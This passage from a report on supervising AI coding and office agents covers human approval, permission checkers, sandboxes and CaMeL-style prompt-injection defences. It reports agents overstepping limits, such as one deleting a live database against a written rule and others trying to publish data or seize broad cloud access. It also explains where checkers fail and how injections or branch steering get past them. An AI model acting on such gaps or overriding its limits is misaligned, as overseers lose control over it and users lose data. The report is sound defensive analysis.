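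The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later figure could also include more of the careless testers, because people who click quickly may get through more prompts. Fatigue can explain only some of the missed commands, because testers missed about 83 per cent even early in a session.

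The sample is large, and chance can't explain a gap this wide. It is less clear how well the result carries over to ordinary work. The code wasn't the testers' own, so they had little to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. A developer whose own database is at stake would presumably check more carefully. But knowing about the evaluation may also have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and sells the product that did better. It gives no false-block rate for either side in this experiment, and that rate matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

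The 13.6 per cent is a rough estimate of what people catch when nobody has told them to look for danger, as is the case in much everyday approval. It is weak evidence of what a person can catch when asked to examine one important action.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode will look safer than it is if the systems flag harmless auto-mode sessions more readily.

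### Why people do better in other studies

People caught far more in two other studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who approved or refused each action separately blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over 40,000 plays, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats.

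One likely reason is that there was much more to catch. About 39 per cent of the actions in Yan's study and 34 per cent of the commands in Wauters's game should have been refused, while Anthropic's testers met one planted command in a whole session. Wauters's players also knew that they were looking for threats. Real work is much closer to Anthropic's set-up, since dangerous requests are rare and come without warning.

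The two studies are more useful for showing which actions people judge well. Only 7 of Yan's 34 participants let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but 30 let it make an unrequested call to the airport. Wauters's players missed 12 per cent of blatantly destructive commands and 35 per cent of attempts to read credentials and similar files. The command they missed most often, 65 per cent of the time, was `npm run analyze`, which ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The script's contents were visible in the log just above the prompt. Players also blocked a lot of harmless work. For example, 45 per cent refused to let the agent clear out a folder of build output, which is a routine step.

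If a reviewer's attention is limited, asking them to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, without testing real people. To illustrate with Anthropic's rates, suppose a session contains four dangerous actions. If the harness asks about only ten actions, including three of the dangerous ones, the reviewer is still fresh and catches 17 per cent of those three, or 0.5 on average. If it asks about every action and the dangerous ones come after the fiftieth prompt, the reviewer catches 5 per cent of the four, or 0.2 on average.

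### Rules written in advance

People could avoid repeated prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan tested this with another 35 participants, who each set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The other group approved 40 per cent. The cause of the difference is unclear, partly because the rules determined which actions people saw. But participants felt equally in control under both arrangements, so users' sense of control is a poor guide to how well a system protects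 them.

"Ask" was a reasonable choice for people who didn't know which actions would come up. Choosing "never" for all spending would have blocked the airport ride that the task required. Rules for broad categories are hard to set in advance, and a narrower rule, such as one for a particular recipient or amount, might have been easier.

### Plans and finished work

Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people read plans, which are in ordinary language, arrive once and can be compared with what the user wanted. It doesn't show that people spot dangers in them. Users ask for changes to a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", so many of the rejections are probably about design.

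A plan also can't mention what the agent hasn't yet discovered. PocketOS's agent decided to delete a volume only after it ran into a credential problem, so a plan for routine work in the test environment is unlikely to have included the deletion. One approval can also cover many actions, since the first option Claude Code normally offers is to carry out the plan in auto mode. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the end result. Confirming intermediate steps would catch some of these changes of direction.

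Reviewing finished work lets a person see what the agent actually did. This suits a pull request, which a colleague can decline, but not an email, which has already been sent. The reviewer also needs time. Just over half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents check the result at the end, but one interviewee said "I'm not going to read anything" with three hours to deliver.

Experienced users seem to move away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, which rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 to around 9 per cent of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping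 in when necessary.

That is plausible, but people don't always interrupt an agent for safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17 per cent). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Watching an agent also gives little protection against an action as fast as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

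### Irreversible actions

The case for human approval is strongest for the few actions that nobody can undo. Claude judged 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in Anthropic's study to be irreversible. Asking for approval of only those actions would produce four prompts in a run of 500 actions, whereas asking at OpenAI's sandbox boundary would produce 36. The 0.8 per cent is a model's estimate from traffic dominated by programming, but even several times as many prompts would leave people time to think about each one. Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer, but that objection is much weaker when only irreversible actions need approval.

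Approval involves giving consent as well as spotting danger, and a checker can't give consent. Only somebody with authority over the database can decide that the agent may delete it. A second model has to infer that decision from what the user said earlier. The tester experiment doesn't bear on this, because its commands were clearly dangerous and no inside knowledge was needed to refuse them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and has called auto mode "arguably" a regression for anyone who already approves every action carefully.

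For approval to work, the prompt has to describe the action's effect. "Delete this volume?" would have been little use at PocketOS if the person answering had assumed, as the agent did, that the volume held only test data. "This will delete the live bookings and their backups" would have been hard to misread. The action should also be denied if nobody answers. In auto mode, when Claude Code recognises a command that would delete a critical folder such as the user's home directory, it shows a prompt in the terminal and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. An agent working overnight can then carry on with something else.

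The harness still has to recognise the action, and that check covers only two deletion commands, so it might not have caught the cleanup script that wiped the options project. Some jobs also consist largely of irreversible actions. An agent that answers customers sends emails all day, and asking a person to approve each one would bring back the fatigue. The company would have to reserve approval for costly actions, such as a refund above a set amount.

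## Approval of actions by a second model

An agent that emails customers all day needs a reviewer that doesn't get tired, so a second model that checks permissions is an obvious choice. Anthropic's permission checker caught far more of the planted commands than the 1,053 testers did, but those commands were clearly dangerous. Many real mistakes are harder to judge because the command looks ordinary but breaks a limit that the user had in mind and never mentioned.

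Permission checkers have spread quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview on 24 March. On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in late October it began extending that default to most Claude apps. Anthropic also offers an automatic mode in its browser extension, so checkers now review more than programming. OpenAI released its equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, in April.

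### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Claude Code sends only some actions to the checker. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives a fixed order, in which the first matching step decides:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which can forbid an action, allow it or require a prompt. It suspends any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for every command that starts with `python`. Otherwise the checker would never see the commands that can do the most damage.
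2. Actions that only read or search run without a check, and so do file edits inside the project folder. The main exceptions are sensitive files, such as Git's own records and Claude Code's settings.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests, connectors' tools and edits outside the project.

Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check because a programmer can review the edits in version control and checking each one would slow down routine coding. In the auth.ts example, the agent could read and edit the file unchecked. Uploading the branch and opening the pull request would normally go to the checker, whose default rules allow both.

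The checker works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to give a one-word verdict and to block the action if in doubt. Most actions pass here, which saves time and money. If the verdict is to block, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second verdict determines whether the action is blocked.

The checker's instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A list of default rules covers actions such as deploying to production, searching for credentials and force-pushing, which overwrites the code's shared history. Users can override most of these rules, but only with specific instructions. As Anthropic explains, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. A few rules hold whatever the user says, including the one against sending private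 data to outsiders.

A subagent needs extra checks because it receives its instructions from the main agent. A checker that saw only the subagent's session would treat those instructions as a user's request, so every task would seem authorised. Claude Code checks the task when the main agent delegates it, checks the subagent's actions as they happen, and reviews the whole record before the main agent reads the result. If that review finds a problem, the main agent still gets the result, but with a warning attached.

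### What the checker does not see

The checker receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision. In the cattrs case, the agent's own argument led it to a looser reading of a requirement, and a checker that read the same argument might have accepted it too. Anthropic removes the tool results because they can contain planted instructions. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send passwords to an outside address, the checker sees only the attempt to send them, which the user never asked for.

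Anthropic also tested the checker with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it was also given the explanations and results. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Hiding the results can leave the checker without facts it needs to judge an action. If the agent cancels a job by a number the user never mentioned, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up, or whose job it is. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better resistance to injection. It has since had the harness supply some of the missing facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the checker.

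The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans them first. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the text with suspicion and keep to the user's request. To succeed, an injection has to get past the probe and also produce an action that the checker classifies as authorised.

### What happens after a refusal

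When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route instead of working around the block. A wrong refusal therefore usually results in one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In March, Anthropic wrote that a Claude Code run would end after repeated refusals if there was no way to ask a person. According to its current documentation, Claude Code instead denies the action and lets the agent keep working. This is more convenient for an overnight job, but it means that repeated refusals no longer stop the run. Claude Code also denies the action if the checker fails to return a verdict.

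### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox and runs anything the sandbox allows without review. Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists examples such as connecting to a blocked network address, editing files outside the permitted folders, or opening a new website in the browser.

Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions in which Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox and denied the other seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. It would therefore have interrupted the user three times instead of 720.

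Auto-review also has access to more information than Anthropic's checker. It can read tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up, though it rarely does. This access makes it more likely to identify whose job the agent is about to cancel, but also exposes it to text from outsiders. OpenAI stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

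### The published error rates

A checker's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks. Anthropic published both rates for the March version of auto mode.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5 | 0.4 |
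| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6 | 17 |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks, but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17 per cent miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", matters most for overeager agents but is the least precise of the rates. It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in that test. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, with more rules and more information, so its rates may be different today.

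In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it detected that the agent was about to force-push but treated "clean up the PR" as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager cases. It caught 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2 per cent when the test also included deletions and tampering. They attribute most of the drop to cases that weren't very serious. They give no sample sizes, and the cases were synthetic, so the 90.3 per cent catch rate doesn't show that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's checker.

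In a test for false blocks, Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of real requests that OpenAI employees had approved by hand. Some of the other 0.9 per cent may have been correct refusals, since people approve many requests without reading them.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

A false-block rate of 0.4 per cent sounds negligible next to a miss rate of 17 per cent. But most actions are harmless, so a small rate can still produce most of the errors. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At Anthropic's March rates:

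```
dangerous actions allowed  = 10 × 0.17     = 1.7,  about 2
dangerous actions blocked  = 10 × 0.83     = 8.3,  about 8
harmless actions blocked   = 9,990 × 0.004 = 40.0, about 40
```

The checker blocks about 48 actions, and only one in six of those is dangerous. A user who reviews them may therefore start overriding the checker as readily as people approve prompts. With the first stage alone, fewer than one dangerous action would get through, but the checker would block about 850 harmless ones. The second stage prevents about 810 of those false blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action.

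Whether that is a good trade depends on the action that gets through. Forty retries do far less harm than a deleted database. But if the agent had to stop 850 times, most users would probably turn the checker off, and then all ten dangerous actions would go ahead.

The rate of ten in 10,000 is an assumption, as nobody has published the real one. The calculation also shows why a count of refusals is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the checker is "doing real work". At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one denial, so false blocks alone could explain the Gusto result.

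### Evidence from attacks and from real use

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

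Apollo retested the checker on a second set of attacks, which Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The gain on unseen attacks shows that Anthropic hadn't just patched the examples it was given. Anthropic warns against reading the 7 per cent as a miss rate for ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

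The evidence from real sessions is weaker because users chose their own mode. A model graded the harm in each flagged session from 0 to 10, with 7 for something like deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm was less common in auto mode at every severity threshold that Anthropic tested.

Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked during the company's internal use. In the first, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the second, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

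In all three cases, the checker could find the problem by comparing the request with the command, without knowing anything else about the company. For example, read-only billing access is obviously different from full control of an account.

### When nobody has stated the limit

Checkers do far worse when they aren't told the limits on what an agent may do. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues ran the first independent test of auto mode (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They wrote 128 requests for routine work on software systems that made the user's aim clear but not the exact targets or the acceptable risk. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

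This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the checker. But even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the checker still missed 70 per cent of the bad ones and blocked 32 per cent of the acceptable ones.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 requests in November to find out why. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen models. The benchmark's reference answer for each request lists what the agent may change, so software could label every action.

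In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment artifacts, the files that experiments leave behind, for a certain range of tickets, but didn't say whose artifacts. The reference answer allowed the agent to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's as well, and the checker approved. When the researchers added the ownership limit to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

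The table gives each checker's error rates in the original runs, then its error rates when it judged the same recorded actions again with the scope written into the request.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope approved, scope stated | Authorised blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
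| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

In the original runs, the checkers barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Claude Code's checker blocked 46 per cent of out-of-scope actions and 37 per cent of authorised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Codex and Qwen Code checkers blocked authorised actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones.

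The verdicts also varied between runs. On the same 24 actions, with the original requests, Claude Code's checker missed 13 in the first round, then 10 and 16 in two repeats. This variation is much too small to explain the drop in misses once the scope was stated.

Yang and colleagues explain that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. The checker therefore had no way to learn those rules.

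### Better models and more information

When Yang and colleagues sent the same actions to a stronger model from each company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. This suggests that the original checkers did not fail simply because they were too weak.

Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests for a second-stage verdict, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. False blocks in a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

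Giving the checker more information about the targets didn't help much either when the limits were unstated. Across nine models tested with a common procedure, the average miss rate was 58 per cent with the standard input and 62 per cent when the checker could also read tool results. A checker that knows a file belongs to a colleague can't tell that deleting it is wrong unless it also knows that colleagues' files are off limits.

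Once the scope was stated, tool results helped the checker. In the common procedure, stating the scope alone cut misses from 58 to 9 per cent, and letting the checker read tool results too cut them to 2 per cent. Tool results made the most difference when an agent cancelled jobs by number. Even with the scope stated, checkers without tool results missed 60 per cent of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4 per cent for checkers with them. Anthropic's decision to hide tool results therefore leads to many more misses in this kind of work.

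The checker still made some errors when it was given the rule. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them. In nearly all of those 16 cases, its reasons mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. That may be a sensible way to judge risk, but it doesn't show that the action was permitted.

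### Why the vendors' results look so different

A miss rate of 17 per cent and one of 54 or 81 per cent can both be right, because the tests contain different actions. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions had already seemed wrong to someone, and most of its synthetic attacks did something recognisably bad, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A checker can detect that a command is destructive or sends data out, but not that it breaks a limit known only to the user or followed by the team out of habit. Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to the different workload.

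The false-block rates differ for a similar reason. Anthropic's 0.4 per cent covers everything its employees' agents did, most of it presumably routine, while the 37 per cent covers commands that cancel jobs, restart services, or delete files and branches, which a cautious checker is more likely to block.

Approving the deletion of a colleague's artifacts may not have been an error, since the user hadn't ruled it out and a person reading the same request might have approved it too. The 93 per cent figure is therefore too harsh as a judgement of the checker's reasoning, but it is about right as a measure of protection, because the colleague loses the files whether or not the checker could have known better.

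The benchmark deliberately leaves details unstated, so it can't show how often agents propose out-of-scope actions in ordinary work. Such proposals almost disappeared when the request named its targets. Claude Code and Qwen Code each proposed at least one out-of-scope action for 31 per cent of the vaguest requests, and Codex did so for 75 per cent. Ordinary requests probably fall between those that name their targets and the vaguest ones, and "clean up old branches" is closer to the vague end.

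The number of out-of-scope actions the agent proposed mattered as much as how well the checker caught them. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 and Codex's proposed 84. If Codex's checker had missed the same share as Claude Code's, it would still have let about 45 through. Of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 13 finished with an out-of-scope change, compared with 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's.

### Writing the scope down

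The simplest remedy is to state the task's scope in the request, which seems to help the agent even more than the checker. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks this way, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 per cent for Claude Code, from 34 to 99 for Codex, and from 21 to 49 for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

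These results show what instructions can achieve when they state every limit correctly, because the researchers took the limits from the reference answers. Real users would have to think of the limits themselves, and partial instructions may help much less. Yang and colleagues cite another experiment that clarified only the environment the agent should work in. The agents still acted on wrong targets in 40 to 49 per cent of the runs that changed something.

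People also find it hard to set rules in advance. Yan's participants, for example, answered "ask" for most of their rules. A company can set some rules once for everybody. Anthropic lets companies describe in ordinary language which repositories, storage and web domains they trust, and recommends writing the description as if for a new engineer. A rule such as "delete only artifacts that belong to the person who asked" can go in the project's standing file, which both the agent and the checker read.

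Vendors can also set limits that the user hasn't stated. Anthropic's default rules now block the deletion of a shared resource that Claude didn't create in the session, unless the user named it. They also block a message that includes sensitive details the user hadn't authorised for that recipient, which might stop the quarterly summary if it contained salaries. A general rule against changing other people's things will sometimes block an agent that has permission. Rules like these may be why Claude Code had the highest false-block rate of the three products as well as the lowest miss rate, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

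### What the vendors warn about

Neither company claims that its checker is sufficient by itself. Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises people to use it where they trust the general direction of the work, but not as a replacement for review of sensitive operations.

Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI found cases in which Auto-review wrongly approved commands. They are fixing these cases, but don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, and that such a model could do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. Internally, OpenAI (2026) combines Auto-review with the sandbox, a list of permitted network destinations, and logs that a second AI system examines after a security alert.

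A limit stated in conversation isn't guaranteed to hold either. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the checker blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the checker rereads the conversation each time, so if a summary of the conversation omits the ban, neither the checker nor the agent will see it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which forbids the command outright, for limits that must hold.

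## Limits enforced outside the model

An enforced limit holds whatever the model decides. A deny rule is one example, because the harness checks every command against it before running it, and no argument in the conversation can change the result. A rule written in the prompt works only as long as the model follows it. PocketOS's agent deleted the database despite having a written rule against destructive commands, and quoted the rule afterwards.

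A limit is enforced outside the model if it would still stop an action that an attacker, or the agent's own reasoning, has fully persuaded the model to take. Prompt rules and training don't pass this test. A permission checker may well stop the action, but it doesn't pass either, because it depends on a second model judging the action correctly. A closed network connection passes because the agent can't upload a file through it, however often it tries.

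Limits have to block a harmful effect however the agent produces it. A deny rule on the command for deleting folders will always stop that command, but an agent that has been persuaded to delete a folder could do so with a short Python script. A sandbox stops both, because the operating system blocks the deletion whichever program attempts it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits on its coding agent Codex apply to every program that Codex starts, including package managers and test runners.

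OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, separates enforced controls from advisory checks. A payment system can enforce a threshold, whereas a reviewing model can only flag a payment for someone to check. OpenAI recommends against relying on advisory checks alone to prevent actions that must never happen automatically.

### How a coding agent's sandbox works

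OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the defaults for Codex on a programmer's own computer. Commands can write only inside the workspace, which consists of the user's current folder and some temporary folders. Within the workspace, Git's records and Codex's own settings stay read-only. If the folder has no version control, Codex recommends a mode that requires approval for every edit.

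In the auth.ts example, Codex could edit the file and run the tests without approval. Saving the change on a branch writes to Git's records, and uploading it uses the network, so both would need approval. Read-only Git records would probably also have saved the options project's history, but the cleanup script could still have deleted everything else in the workspace.

Network access is off by default. A user who turns it on can send the traffic through a proxy that permits only listed domains, and a denied domain stays blocked even if a broader rule allows it. The proxy is a separate setting, so turning on network access without it gives the agent unrestricted access. Web searches normally use OpenAI's stored index instead of live pages, which reduces the risk of prompt injection without removing it.

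Codex's cloud version also removes secrets before the agent starts. Each task begins with a setup phase, in which scripts install the software the project needs, using internet access and any passwords or keys the user has configured. OpenAI then deletes these secrets, so even an agent fully persuaded by an attacker can't leak them. By default, it also closes the internet connection before the agent starts.

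Keys on a programmer's laptop usually stay where they are. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that lets users forbid Codex to read certain files, such as those with names ending in `.env`, where programmers often keep keys. This protects a key only if its file matches the pattern, and PocketOS's token was in a file unrelated to the task.

When a task needs a key, a credential broker can hold it. This separate program adds the key to approved requests on their way out, so the agent can use the key without having it. OpenAI recommends this arrangement, and Anthropic offers a version of it in Claude Code's cloud sessions. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a similar design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where an audit had found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file. Isolating the agents added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection,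 which is negligible when the model takes half a second or more to respond. A broker prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. PocketOS's agent could still have deleted the volume through a broker for Railway's API, unless the broker refused deletions.

At OpenAI, administrators set requirements for Codex that staff can't override. Staff can choose read-only or workspace mode, but not full access. Codex can reach approved domains automatically but needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and the text-sharing site pastebin.com is blocked. Some routine commands, such as one that lists pull requests, may run outside the sandbox. Each exception removes the sandbox's protection for the commands it covers, so a rule allowing every `python` command would let Codex run any Python code without that protection.

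### Backups, staging copies and delayed deletion

A sandbox can't protect a system that the agent has to change. The remaining limits take effect after the agent has acted, and the same test applies to them, namely whether an agent trying to destroy the data could also destroy the means of recovering it.

- **Backups** pass if the agent's credentials can't delete or overwrite them. Railway's off-site copies passed, and the ones on the deleted volume didn't. Even a backup that passes can't restore whatever has changed since somebody made it. Nobody knows whether a backup works until they have restored something from it.
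- **A staging copy** lets the agent try a change where failure costs little. It passes if the credentials available there open nothing else. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent found a token that also worked on the live one.
- **Delayed deletion** hides the data at once and erases it later. It passes if the agent can't shorten the delay or empty the bin itself. The delay should also be longer than the longest period in which nobody is likely to look, so a week is much safer than 48 hours.

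None of these measures can recall an email or a leaked file. Stopping the agent may not end the damage either. OpenAI points out that another service can still hold a valid token from a task after the task ends, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. A company therefore has to be able to both stop running work and revoke credentials.

### CaMeL on one email task

An office agent often has to read outsiders' text and send messages in the same task, so blocking either would make it unable to do such tasks. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, instead restricts what the outsiders' text can influence. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

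1. **Plan.** One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program, roughly like this:

```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message)   # must be an address
send_email(to=address, body="Don't forget we meet tomorrow")
```

2. **Fetch.** Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the first line and stores the email. The planner never sees it.
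3. **Read.** A second model, the reader, receives the email and the question. It has no tools, and its answer has to have the form of an email address.
4. **Label.** The interpreter records where each value came from. The email is untrusted, and so is the address, because the reader took it from the email.
5. **Check.** Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy that the recipient must be trusted. If the address belongs to a known contact, the reminder goes out. If not, the system can ask the user.

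Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker. The planner never reads the instruction, and the reader can't forward anything. At worst, the reader can return the attacker's address as Bob's, and then the policy applies. Even if the user wrongly approved the address, the attacker would receive only a meeting reminder, because the planner had already set the text.

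Willison proposed the two models in 2023, but without the labels. The CaMeL paper showed why the two models alone weren't enough. If Bob had asked for a document and his address was in some meeting notes, an attacker who could edit the notes could change the address and have the document sent elsewhere, even though the plan would run exactly as written.

### How much work still gets done

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office-type tasks with planted attacks. In two later reruns, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed fewer than half of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested 629 attacks and reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. *Trident* (2026) reports a completion rate of 42 to 46 per cent, about half that of an undefended agent. Both papers present rival designs, and results depend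 on the models and policies used, so these completion figures may be somewhat low.

The gap is far wider when the agent's plan depends on something it has to read first. *Trident* includes a new benchmark, ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks have a plan that depends partly on such content. One task asks the agent to handle whatever a caterer's email requests and pay from the team's account. The table gives percentages for GPT-4.1 first, then Claude Sonnet 4.5.

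| Design | AgentDojo tasks done, no attack | ReplanInject tasks done, under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83 / 87 | 20 / 59 | 68 / 13 |
| CaMeL | 42 / 46 | 10 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| FIDES, all requests approved | 51 / 85 | 37 / 75 | 6.5 / 6.0 |
| Trident, all requests approved | 68 / 79 | 54 / 64 | 4.1 / 3.4 |

CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, some of which included attacks. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from an attacker. In another 377, the reader failed to extract what the program needed.

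The tests use older models because the defences would have made little difference to newer ones, which resist these attacks unaided. The table therefore shows what each design adds to a weak model, rather than how safe or useful that design would be with a current one.

### What later work has changed

CaMeL was built for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, whose planner treated the request as coming from its user. The third agent followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

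Their fix separates the request from the data when one agent messages another. The request is a plain instruction that can't depend on anything a tool returned, and the data is a set of sealed values that the receiving planner can use but not read. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and never with the fix.

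*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write its program before it sees the screen, so the program must cover everything the screen might show. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

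An attacker can also choose which branch of a fixed plan the agent follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most of their programs include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to the attacker's site without adding anything to the plan.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that the labels also have a gap. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the second assignment never runs, and the interpreter leaves `urgent` labelled as trusted even though its value depends on what the email contained. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their own version inherits this flaw.

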